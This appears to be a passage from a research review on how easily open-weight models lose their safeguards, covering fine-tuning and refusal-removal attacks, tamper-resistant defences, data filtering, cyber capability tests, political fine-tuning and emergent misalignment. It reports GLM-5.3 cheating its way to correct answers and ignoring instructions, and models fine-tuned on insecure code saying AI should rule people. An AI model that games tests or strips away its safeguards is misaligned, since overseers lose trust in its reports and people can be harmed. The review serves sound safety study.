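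The harmfulness score comes from StrongREJECT, an existing test that scores each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. This is an improvement on counting refusals, since vague or rambling answers score low. A score of 0.80 is not a compliance rate of 80%, because a model could reach it by answering every request fairly well or most of them very well. A model's worst case is the highest score that any of the nine attacks produced within the cap.

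All 21 models, including the five with special training, had worst-case scores above 0.74. The ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. An attacker would not have needed to pick the best method, because the six kinds of harmful fine-tuning averaged between 0.76 and 0.84 across the models. Adapters did almost as well as retraining every weight (0.81 against 0.82), so people who share small files instead of complete models lose very little effectiveness. The two kinds of harmless fine-tuning also raised scores, to an average of 0.35 for the 8-billion-weight chat version of Llama 3, so accidental loss of safety was evidently not limited to the models of 2023.

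The worst cases show what a patient attacker can achieve. A hobbyist who tries one method once may have much less success. Picking the best of 40 trials also slightly overstates the attack's strength, because some of the best trial's lead is luck. The choice of test matters somewhat too, since results on three other safety tests correlated positively but only loosely with StrongREJECT (0.54 to 0.71). These are reasons to distrust the second decimal place of the scores, but they don't seem large enough to threaten the main result, given that six different attacks produced similar scores.

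Hossain and colleagues also ran shorter searches on two larger models and found them no safer. With a harmful adapter, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, against 0.81 for the version with 8 billion weights, and the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 reached 0.93, against 0.83 for the smaller version. A second kind of attack on Qwen3-32B gave 0.88, against 0.89 for the smaller version. Two models are a small sample, however, and both are far smaller than the biggest open-weight models of 2026, which have trillions of weights.

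The second stage of training, which includes safety training, had opposite effects in the two main families. It made Qwen3 models slightly harder to make harmful. The version with 4 billion weights averaged 0.76 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for the same model after pretraining alone, and its worst case was 0.85 instead of 0.89. The lower scores came partly from more refusals and partly from poorer answers. In the Llama 3 family, the chat versions were more harmful after the attacks than the pretrained ones, noticeably at 1 billion weights and only slightly at 3 and 8 billion. They refused about as often but gave better answers. Apparently, training a model to answer clearly and usefully also improves its answers to harmful requests once it stops refusing them.

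In both families, the worst-case differences are modest. After tampering, a model that had safety training behaves nearly the same as one that never did, as one would expect if safety training mostly hides abilities.

### Models trained to resist tampering

In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue that anyone can undo any model's safeguards with enough data and training, so a defence can at most make the job too laborious to be worthwhile.

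To try to stop fine-tuning from removing refusals, developers can repeatedly simulate that fine-tuning during safety training and adjust the weights to make it less effective. TAR is the best-known method of this type. A second approach, circuit breaking, trains the model so that harmful material disrupts its internal activity and prevents it from forming a usable answer. Other methods disturb the model's internal activity during training and teach it to behave safely despite the disturbance.

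Developers of such defences have often reported that their models withstood thousands or even tens of thousands of steps or examples of hostile training. (A step is one update of the weights, usually based on a batch of examples.) In a review that first appeared in 2025, Casper and colleagues looked at tests by people other than the developers, and the best result they knew of was a model that withstood several hundred steps.

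Part of the explanation is that the effect of a training step depends on the settings and the training data, so an attack with better settings may do in a few hundred steps what a poorly configured one could not do in ten thousand. Casper and colleagues also point out that each defence has been trained against only a narrow class of attacks. An outside tester can use a different kind of attack, and a safeguard that holds against one kind of tampering can fail against another.

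The most direct evidence comes from Hossain and colleagues, who rebuilt seven published defences, applied each to three models with 8 billion weights, and ran the same attacks and searches as before. Four of the defences left the average score for malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended figure on the two models that had been through the second stage of training. They then tuned two of the seven against a weakened attack, a short run with few harmful examples in the data, which is closer to what some of the inventors had in mind. Against this attack, one of the two, Booster, cut the harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version, neither defence kept the score below 0.82 on any of the three models. The original claims may well have been accurate for the attacks the inventors used.

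Some defences also damage the model they protect. TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness score of the Llama 3 chat model by 0.12, the largest improvement among the five specially trained versions. But before any attack, the TAR version scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the ordinary version. Eight percentage points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. Two other defences cut the MMLU-Pro scores of Llama models to between 7% and 9%, and the models' harmfulness scores after an attack still averaged at least 0.70.

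The milder defences may still be worth using, because accidents are more like the weakened attack than the strong one. A version of Llama 3 defended with CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, averaged 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning instead of 0.35, and lost almost none of its ability. That would help users who fine-tune a model for ordinary purposes and never think about its refusals. Against malicious attacks, the average was 0.85 with or without CRL.

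It is also unclear how much protection a model would gain from truly resisting several thousand steps of fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues note that a run of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Developers rarely publish hostile fine-tuning tests of their own models. As far as the reviewers knew, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported running such tests before release.

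### Filtering the pretraining data

If safety training covers up knowledge from pretraining, a developer could try leaving that knowledge out of the pretraining text. The model would then lack the knowledge to help even if someone removed its refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from the full collection of text and others from filtered versions.

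A list of keywords flagged about one document in twelve. In the strictest version of the filter, the researchers dropped every flagged document. In a milder version, they ran a small classifier on the flagged documents in the last part of the training data and kept those it rated harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with a multiple-choice biology exam that is harmless but overlaps with what a weapon-maker would need to know. The filtered models did much worse on it than the unfiltered one, and about as well on everything else. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, training them for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models remained substantially resistant, and for more than ten times as long as models with the best defences that developers can add after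 pretraining.

Ten thousand steps is far more than the five that broke Llama 2's safety training in 2023, but the two figures measure different things. The five steps changed whether a model would answer, while the attacker in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment had to teach the model a subject, which required a large body of specialist text. The computing time alone probably wouldn't be a serious obstacle, but Casper and colleagues think it is unclear whether obtaining the text would be one in practice.

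When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models relevant text, as a search tool might, the models could use it to answer the questions. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no defence or combination in the study withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents. How much this weakens the case for filtering depends on how well a model that lacks the filtered knowledge can find and use the right papers for a complicated task. Human experts search more effectively than beginners, and models may be similar, but Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test on large models.

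The models were also small and had limited knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model scored 50% on the exam, where guessing gives 25%. A larger model might infer more of a subject from what the filter left in, and so need stricter filtering. Casper and colleagues cite an attempt with gpt-oss in which filtering proved ineffective, and suggest that the details of how a developer filters may matter a lot. Mistakes are also expensive, because they may be discovered only at the end of a long training run, and the developer might have to start again.

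### Cyberattack data and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI applied a version of this idea to hacking in Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion weights. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and from the practice environments used for reinforcement learning, while keeping general coding skills. On a company test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the filtering.

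The filtered model therefore failed 19% of tasks, twice the 9.5% failure rate without the filter. But Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved only 33.3%. The score rose by 48 points with the filter and would have risen by 57 without it, so filtering reduced the gain by about a sixth.

The company's stated aim was to avoid advancing the overall frontier of hacking ability with an open release. By its own count, a rival open-weight model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%. On this test, the unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro would have given attackers something better than they could already download, but the filtered version did not.

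*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, is less reassuring. It describes trials on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June, and was the first open-weight model to do so. In July the institute had estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones in offensive hacking, and it found that this gap had broadly held. If the filtering widened the gap, the effect was too small to stand out. The unfiltered version might have narrowed the gap, but the institute's comparison includes only the K3.1 Pro that Moonshot released.

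The filter removed much less capability than the one in the biology experiment, for at least two reasons. First, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with a much larger amount of later training. The filter therefore seems to apply to that later training, which would leave in place whatever K3 had learned about hacking during pretraining. Second, a good programmer already knows much of what a hacker needs. Casper and colleagues list hacking as an open question for filtering because attack and defence draw on the same skills. Moonshot also compared two models that nobody had tampered with, so its results don't show how easily fine-tuning could restore the missing 9.5 points.

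### Harms that filtering cannot address

Casper and colleagues conclude from the work so far that filtering training data can build durable safeguards when it removes an entire field of science or engineering. It has not done so for very narrow scientific topics, or for general tendencies such as producing toxic language or complying with harmful requests. The difference between whole fields and general tendencies makes sense, because a field like virology has its own vocabulary and literature, which a filter can recognise and a model can do without for most purposes. Abusive and deceptive text uses ordinary words, and a model can't learn enough about people to be useful without also learning how to insult or mislead them.

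The same reasoning applies to persuasion. A model learns to persuade from speeches, advertisements, sermons, court arguments, newspaper columns and much of ordinary conversation. Removing all of this from the training data would leave a much worse model that knew very little about politics. A filter could not remove only the harmful part, because an honest campaigner and a covert propagandist might use the same leaflet. The propagandist's leaflet is harmful because of who is sending it and what they are hiding, and neither is in the text.

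Even if a developer managed to remove the material, it would be easy to put back. Detailed text about dangerous pathogens is fairly rare, but anyone can collect thousands of partisan articles in an afternoon and fine-tune a model on them, or paste a manifesto into the prompt. The same is largely true of fraud and harassment, which need little specialist knowledge.

For these harms, refusals remain the main safeguard a developer can build into the weights, and they may be weaker here than for other harms. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on harmless data, safety seemed consistently more fragile for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories. They suspected that the original safety training had covered some subjects less thoroughly than others, but they could not rule out the pretraining data as a cause.

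## Tests of models whose refusals have been removed

Tests of uncensored models can measure whether a model answers harmful requests or whether its answers would help anyone do harm. Most published figures are compliance rates, which show only whether a model answers. A few studies have also measured what altered models know or can do.

### Sokhansanj's test of shared models

For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj tested 20 modified models from Hugging Face and five unmodified ones. A script picked the modified models, favouring large and recent ones within each family, so they are not a random sample. The smallest has 14 billion weights, while the most common size among the uncensored repositories in the study is about 8 billion.

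Sokhansanj used DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, to draft the test requests, then edited them by hand. Standard lists of harmful requests were unsuitable because people who make uncensored models may have trained on them. The article gives the number of requests as 50, but its appendix lists 49. The results also fit 49 better, because 50 requests with one answer each could not produce a rate of 39%.

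Twelve of the requests are general and cover subjects such as drugs, phishing, racism and Holocaust denial. Another 14 relate to EU rules, for example on discrimination and manipulative design, and 23 relate to Chinese rules. Many readers outside China would see nothing wrong with some of the requests in the Chinese group, such as one for a poem praising Tibetan independence. The abstract mentions election disinformation, but none of the listed requests concerns an election. The closest are requests for false political news, including a report of a vote that the European Parliament never held, so the test is weak evidence about election disinformation.

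GPT-5 sorted the answers into full compliance, partial compliance (a vague or limited answer), several types of refusal, and nonsense or errors. The compliance rate counts both full and partial compliance. Sokhansanj also classified 300 answers by hand, and for 99.7% of them GPT-5 agreed on whether the model had complied. Neither judged whether the answers were correct.

On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. One of the unmodified models, a version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained further, raised that second average by complying with 39%, while the other four averaged about 14%.

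Some accounts quote 74.1% for the modified models instead of 80.0%. The lower figure comes from the preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, which also gives 18.8% for unmodified models. The preprint used the same design but a smaller DeepSeek model as judge. When Sokhansanj later compared several judges on the 300 hand-marked answers, this one matched the hand marking on compliance in only 89.0% of cases. The change of judge probably explains most of the difference, so 80.0% is the better figure. The change may also explain why the preprint describes a notable increase in errors among modified models, whereas GPT-5 classed only 0.6% of their answers as errors and 2.6% as nonsense.

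Neither pair of averages compares the same models before and after modification. Judging by their names, only four of the 20 modified models clearly come from one of the five unmodified ones. The preprint gives their individual scores:

| Base model | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 4% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 12% | 82% and 96% (two versions) |
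| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 41% | 59% |

These pairs support the main result, although the size of the increase varies a lot. Alice, a company that sells AI safety services, also put 110 dangerous requests to six models before and after refusal-direction removal, and compliance rose in all six. Alice has a commercial interest in showing that safeguards are fragile, but academic experiments support the same conclusion.

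Modification made the least difference in the bias category, while compliance with requests for harmful instructions rose from almost zero to more than 75%. Sokhansanj suggests that people who remove refusals may care less about making a model produce prejudiced text.

Larger modified models were no more compliant than smaller ones. In the preprint, three modified models with 14 billion weights scored 88%, 67% and 59%, while the one with 70 billion scored 57%. The two largest modified models were among the least compliant, but both came from the Llama family, so the test can't separate the effects of size and family. How a model was modified may matter more. The most compliant was a merge of other models, and several others near the top had been fine-tuned further as well as having their refusal direction removed.

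### The safety gap

A small model may answer every question about biological weapons and get most of them wrong. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, therefore combined compliance with a measure of knowledge. The researchers, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, defined a model's effective dangerous capability as

E = C × A

where

- C is the share of dangerous requests that the model answers;
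- A is the share of multiple-choice questions on related subjects that it gets right.

The safety gap is E for the model without its safeguards minus E for the original.

To measure C, the researchers used 1,111 requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and an automatic judge of compliance. To measure A, they used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves. They took the option to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so that they could measure its knowledge even if it would normally refuse to respond.

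The tests covered five Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights, and five Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion. Before their refusals were removed, most of the Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the requests about biological weapons. Afterwards, compliance reached as much as 95%. Removing refusals hardly changed accuracy on the biology questions, which rose with model size from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest.

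The safety gap therefore widens as models grow. Suppose that removing the safeguards raises compliance from 5% to 95% in both the smallest and the largest Llama model. E then rises from 0.03 to 0.52 in the smallest and from 0.04 to 0.81 in the largest. The two look almost equally safe with their safeguards on, so a developer who tests them only that way will miss most of the difference. The pattern was similar for chemistry and hacking, and in the Qwen models.

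This is compatible with Sokhansanj's finding that size made no clear difference. Small and large models can be equally likely to answer, even though large models contain more knowledge.

The formula probably understates how much size matters, because it includes correct guesses, and guessing alone should score 25%. Corrected for guessing, a score of 55% becomes (55 − 25)/75 = 40%, and 85% becomes 80%. The largest Llama model's corrected score is therefore about twice the smallest model's, while its uncorrected score is only about one and a half times as high.

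A larger problem is that the formula measures knowledge with harmless questions, on the assumption that the model can apply it to harmful requests. Answering a multiple-choice question is easier than guiding somebody through weeks of laboratory work. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that E may be too high if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. They would have preferred to use realistic dangerous requests with answers from experts, but they knew of no such test, and publishing one could be a security risk.

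### Loss of ability after removal

Removing refusals barely changed the models' multiple-choice scores, but fine-tuning made their open-ended answers worse. Dombrowski and colleagues asked the same models 100 harmless trivia questions and let them answer in their own words. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, rated the quality of the answers, and the fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points below the originals. Models fine-tuned on harmless data also got worse, so the damage seems to come from this kind of fine-tuning in general. Refusal-direction removal left the quality about the same.

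Sokhansanj goes further and writes that modified models perform comparably on harmless tasks. But the article's test included only harmful requests, so it can't directly support this claim. The low rate of nonsense shows only that the modified models still write coherent text.

The expected damage also depends on who alters the model, since the TamperBench experiments left some models badly damaged and others only slightly. Someone who downloads an uncensored model from a stranger can't tell from its compliance rate how badly it was damaged.

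There is little evidence either way for very large models. Dombrowski and colleagues' software could alter models of up to about 300 billion weights on a machine with eight high-end GPUs. They had to write separate code and use a compressed copy to fine-tune their largest model, the 405-billion-weight Llama, and they could not apply the gentler method, refusal-direction removal, to it.

Fine-tuning did less damage to bigger models, so a model with trillions of weights might lose very little, but that is a long way to extrapolate from 405 billion. Many of the biggest models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a fraction of the weights are active for each input. The Llama and Qwen models in this experiment did not, so it is hard to know whether the result applies to models that do.

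### GLM-5.3

Newer models can do more than answer questions. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reports on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and had limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with similar abilities.

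In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Part of the difference may come from filters that only a closed model's developer can enforce. A bypass rate is also not quite the same as the compliance rate of a permanently altered model. Permanent removal seems affordable too. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200.

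Anthropic measured hacking ability separately. According to Vonk, one test gave each model known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and counted how often it built a complete working attack. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). On 100 tasks involving other open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, had managed none. The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are small enough to be due to chance.

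Even if GLM-5.3 complied with every such request, it would fail at about seven browser attacks in eight. This may not matter much to a hacker, who can easily check whether an attack works and try again. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 73% of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because failures will cluster on the flaws that are harder to exploit. Someone following bad advice about a pathogen can't check it as quickly, so wrong answers offer more protection in biology than in hacking.

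Known flaws are also less useful to a criminal than unknown ones, since software companies can fix them. Vonk describes a trial closer to a real attack, in which an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a copy of a popular browser for a day with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. The trial shows what the model can do for an expert, who may know which targets are promising and when the model has gone wrong. A beginner might get much less out of it.

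An outside test had more mixed results. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that Irregular, an AI security company, ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though behind the leading closed ones. In separate tests the model repeatedly ignored instructions, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it reached some correct answers by cheating. Testers therefore need to check how a model got a result before counting it as evidence of ability.

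### Compliance and added harm

A compliance rate overstates harm when the answers are wrong, or when they are right but easy to find elsewhere. The developer of a refusal-removal tool told NPR that AI is just a system for processing and retrieving information, like a search engine. If so, a model adds very little when it explains what is already on the first page of search results.

The comparison with a search engine is fair for a single fact, but less so for GLM-5.3, which wrote and tested attacks instead of looking them up. A chatbot can also encourage a person and respond to their particular mistakes. Sam Hunter of NCITE, the counterterrorism research consortium, told NPR that some altered models reacted to a bomb plan with bubbly enthusiasm, and he worried about the effect on someone with no other social contact. Compliance rates and knowledge tests would not measure this kind of encouragement.

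Added harm is the difference between what people can do with the uncensored model and what they could do with the best alternative. To measure it, researchers could give volunteers the same task and randomly assign them a search engine alone, a search engine and an ordinary model, or a search engine and the same model without its refusals. If volunteers with the uncensored model succeeded more often or finished sooner than those with the ordinary one, the difference would be the effect of removing refusals. None of the figures above comes from such a comparison.

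It is hard to find a task that is dangerous enough for the ordinary model to refuse but safe enough for volunteers to complete. Tasks on simulated computer networks meet both conditions fairly well. In biology, researchers would have to use a harmless laboratory procedure, which the ordinary model would also help with. They could still compare the uncensored model with a search engine alone, but the result would be an upper limit on what removing refusals adds, because it assumes the ordinary model would refuse every dangerous request.

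The best alternative also changes over time. With thousands of uncensored models already on Hugging Face, one more adds little unless it is more capable or easier to run than the rest. An altered version of a new, much stronger model could add a lot, even if it complied less often.

On 6 October, more than a month after Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted that no serious attacks had been publicly attributed to the model (cited in Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used, or whether the attacker used one at all.

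Accuracy matters much less for fraud and propaganda. A phishing message needs to fool its reader, and a false news story can do harm because it is false. Multiple-choice science questions can't measure how well a model writes either one. A capable person could write both without AI, but an uncensored model might increase the volume, lower the cost or make the text more persuasive. A useful test would therefore have to count the hours saved or measure what readers believed and did afterwards.

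## Experiments on training a model's politics and persuasiveness

Some researchers have trained models to express particular political views and checked the result with questionnaires. Others have trained models to be more persuasive and measured whether people change their minds after reading a model's text or talking to it. Each kind of training has worked at least once. Few studies combine the two, so it is unclear whether a model with strong political views persuades people of them any better than an ordinary model does.

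### Left-wing and right-wing models

Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 24 chatbots 11 political questionnaires, ten times each. Most questionnaires placed most of the chatbots left of centre. Rozado then tried to shift a model's politics deliberately, using GPT-3.5 Turbo and OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. LeftWingGPT was trained on 34,434 passages, about 7.6 million tokens, from magazines such as *The New Yorker*, books by left-leaning writers, and answers GPT-3.5 Turbo had written from a left-wing point of view. RightWingGPT was trained on 31,848 passages of equivalent right-wing material, and DepolarizingGPT on 14,293 longer passages meant to combine both sides.

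On the questionnaires, the left-wing model moved left, the right-wing model moved right, and the depolarizing one scored nearer the middle. Rozado plots these shifts on charts. Because GPT-3.5's weights are closed, the public could use the three models through a website but could not download them.

Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024), in *PoliTune*, did much the same with adapters for two open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They collected right-wing posts from Truth Social and left-wing posts from Reddit, then used a larger Llama model to discard unsuitable posts and turn the rest into instructions with answers. This produced 9,000 right-wing and 11,000 left-wing examples. Smaller sets of 2,800 and 2,300, which paired each instruction with one answer from each side, also worked. The training needed only one GPU.

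GPT-4 rated the models' answers from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right), and right-wing training moved Llama's scores close to 20. Charts of the models' positions on the Political Compass, a popular online questionnaire, also showed shifts in the intended directions. But the GPT-4 ratings covered only five prompts, two of which are identical as printed, and all five asked about parties, politicians or the model's own ideology. The sample answers also match the intended politics less consistently than the charts do. The right-wing version of Mistral calls public education "a joke", but the left-wing version describes itself as a libertarian.

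### Finer positions and other languages

Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, tried to train models to express five American political positions: progressive left, left wing, centre, right wing and conservative right. They collected statements by 447 politicians and placed each politician on this scale according to whose bills they had co-sponsored in Congress. GPT-4o then rewrote the statements as first-person answers to questions. These 21,818 questions and answers were the largest part of the training data, which also included party manifestos, rankings of statements and descriptions of bills. The three models, Phi-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, had between 2.7 and 8 billion weights. The researchers trained them with LoRA on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, which was modest by 2025 standards.

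The Political Compass scores people from −10 to 10 on an economic and a social axis. After fine-tuning, the progressive-left and centrist models scored 7.4 points apart. When the researchers only told the original models which position to take, the gap was 2.4 points. Fine-tuning separated neighbouring positions much less. On the economic axis, the progressive-left and left-wing models scored 1.0 point apart and the models for the two right-wing positions 1.9 points apart, and neither gap was statistically significant.

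The size of the effect also depended heavily on the questionnaire. The 7.4-point gap between the progressive-left and centre models is 37% of the Compass scale. On another questionnaire, scored from −100 to 100, even the two extremes, the progressive-left and conservative-right models, ended up 28 points apart, or 14% of the scale.

A third test was closer to real political behaviour. The researchers asked each model whether it would co-sponsor 1,000 real bills and compared the answers with the records of members of Congress. The fine-tuned models fell within the normal range for real members of the intended group in 13 of 15 cases, compared with 8 of 15 for models that only had a prompt. The prompted models tended to overdo it. All three were too far left when told to be left-wing and too far right when told to be right-wing. Fine-tuning had the opposite fault at one end, and made all three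 progressive-left models more moderate than the typical progressive in Congress. So on this test, somebody who wanted a believable moderate partisan would gain from fine-tuning, and somebody who wanted a zealot could simply ask for one. (The models could see which party each bill's sponsor belonged to, so some of them may have been voting for the party and not the policy.)

All of this training and testing was in English. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (2025) tests whether the effect carries over to other languages. Weeber, Ceron and Padó selected 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from party manifestos written in English, from seven countries. They trained adapters for Phi-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B to agree with one side and disagree with the other. They tested the models in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian on 239 statements from European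 websites that match voters with parties.

Opinions moved in the intended direction on most issues in all five languages. After training, the languages differed significantly on only one issue, the welfare state, and only in the right-wing version of Llama. Right-wing training had a much stronger effect than left-wing training, which Weeber and colleagues attribute to the models' left-leaning starting point. They report the shifts as charts, so the sizes are hard to compare with those in other studies. All five are Western European languages with plenty of pretraining text, so the result may not hold for Arabic or Chinese.

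### Questionnaires and free text

A questionnaire forces a model to make a choice it might never make in ordinary use. A chatbot asked about gun control may well list arguments on both sides or decline to take a position, but a four-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" allows neither. When Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, let models answer 105 political prompts in their own words, unmodified models often avoided the question instead of showing a bias. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Röttger and colleagues, in which models gave substantially different answers to the Political Compass when they could write freely.

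Fine-tuning can widen the difference when the training examples resemble the test. Weeber and colleagues trained their models on examples in the same format as their questionnaire, with a statement and an instruction to agree or disagree. A model could learn from these to give right-wing answers to the questionnaire and still write as it did before. To check, the researchers had the models write short opinion pieces on subjects such as privatisation and policing, and a larger model judged which way each one leaned. On nearly every issue, the right-trained models wrote the least left-wing texts and the left-trained models the most. But on most issues, almost all the models still leaned left in what they wrote, whatever their training.

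Rozado accepts that forced choices are a valid concern, but points out that scores varied little when a model retook the same questionnaire (by about 8% in the median case) and that most of the questionnaires agreed with one another. This is a good answer to critics who think the results are random, but it doesn't show that the scores predict what a model will write, because a questionnaire can give the same misleading result every time.

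### Prompting a persona instead

Fine-tuning is only worth doing if it achieves something a prompt cannot, and prompts alone can produce large shifts in a model's political answers. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven open-weight models answer the 62 statements of the Political Compass in the character of 200,000 invented people, such as a historian from Ankara. When they added the label "right-authoritarian" to each description, every model moved in that direction. On a 20-point scale, Llama 3.1 8B moved 4.5 points to the right on economics and 3.7 points towards authority, while Llama 3.1 70B moved 4.7 and 7.2 points.

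Prompts were less dependable in the other direction. The label "left-libertarian" moved three of the four smaller models to the right on economics, one of them by 2.8 points. Small differences in set-up also seem to matter. In an earlier study by much the same team, *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues, 2024), this label moved Mistral 7B 2.2 points to the left, whereas in the later study it moved the same model 0.7 points to the right.

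Fine-tuning's advantage over prompting seems less certain for larger models. Paschalides and colleagues compared the two only in models of up to 8 billion weights. Bernardelle and colleagues found that larger models tended to respond more strongly to a right-authoritarian label than smaller models in the same family. Prompting a model with 70 billion weights might therefore have as much effect as the adapters had on the small ones, but neither group made that comparison.

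### What an adapter adds

An adapter could still be useful because its slant persists, whereas an instruction has to compete with whatever else the user types. Bernardelle and colleagues cite evidence that models become less consistent in a persona over long conversations, and a fine-tuned model might hold its position better. This is plausible, but none of these experiments tested whether a fine-tuned model keeps its slant when a user argues against it or tells it to argue the other side. The adapters of Paschalides and colleagues were also trained on examples that began by telling the model it had a strong and unwavering ideology, without naming it, so they may be less partisan when the prompt leaves that out.

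A slant trained into a model's weights is easier to hide than a prompt when people download the model and run it themselves, because they can read any prompt that comes with it but cannot see a slant by reading the weights. Someone who runs a chatbot website can hide a prompt from visitors as easily as an adapter. Because the slant transfers between languages, training in English also affects users who write only in Italian. The transfer also makes the slant easier to detect, because a test in English should pick up much of what an Italian user would get.

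A prompt is easier to share than an adapter because it works with almost any model, while an adapter works with only one. People have still used altered models for political purposes. Examples include GPT-4chan, which was trained on posts from a message board, and CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites. Researchers disagree about whether to release more of these models. Paschalides and colleagues released theirs, while Weeber and colleagues did not because others might use them for harmful purposes such as running social media bots.

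### Emergent misalignment

Training on one subject can change how a model behaves on others. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The models then sometimes gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code, for example by saying that AI should rule over people. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. If it is common, an adapter trained for one narrow purpose could have much wider effects than its maker intended.

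Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested 12 open-weight models in a large replication, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, and found the effect consistently in only two. It was concentrated in DeepSeek and Qwen models with more than 200 billion weights, and its severity rose with size (a correlation of 0.67). The models usually learned the intended task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the problem in most cases and preserved more than 90% of task performance.

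However, two in twelve is not a general rate. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which the effect appeared with all four mixtures of pretraining data. Testers who use different questions will also report different rates for the same model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven, which means that a model can answer some questions normally and others badly.

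Shared uncensored models most commonly have about 8 billion weights, far below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect. Emergent misalignment may therefore be rare among them, though the experiment by Tice and colleagues is a reason not to rely on this. The risk is probably higher for people who fine-tune the much larger open-weight models of 2026.

A model that passes a test may still misbehave. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also cites a study of three remedies already used in production. They reduced the misbehaviour, but some prompts, including harmless ones, could still trigger it.

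It is unknown whether partisan training has side effects of this kind. Weeber and colleagues note that they tested their adapters almost entirely for political opinions, and the other political experiments were similarly narrow. A model trained on angry social media posts could plausibly become ruder, less truthful or more willing to help with harassment, and a political questionnaire would not detect these changes.

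### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested whether models can change people's political opinions in three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a position on one of 707 political issues from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models instructed to argue for that position, and rated their agreement again. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference in final opinion between these participants and a control group who had no such conversation.

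They tried several ways of making the models more persuasive:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| A second model picks the best of at least 12 possible replies (two open-weight Llama models) | 2.32 |
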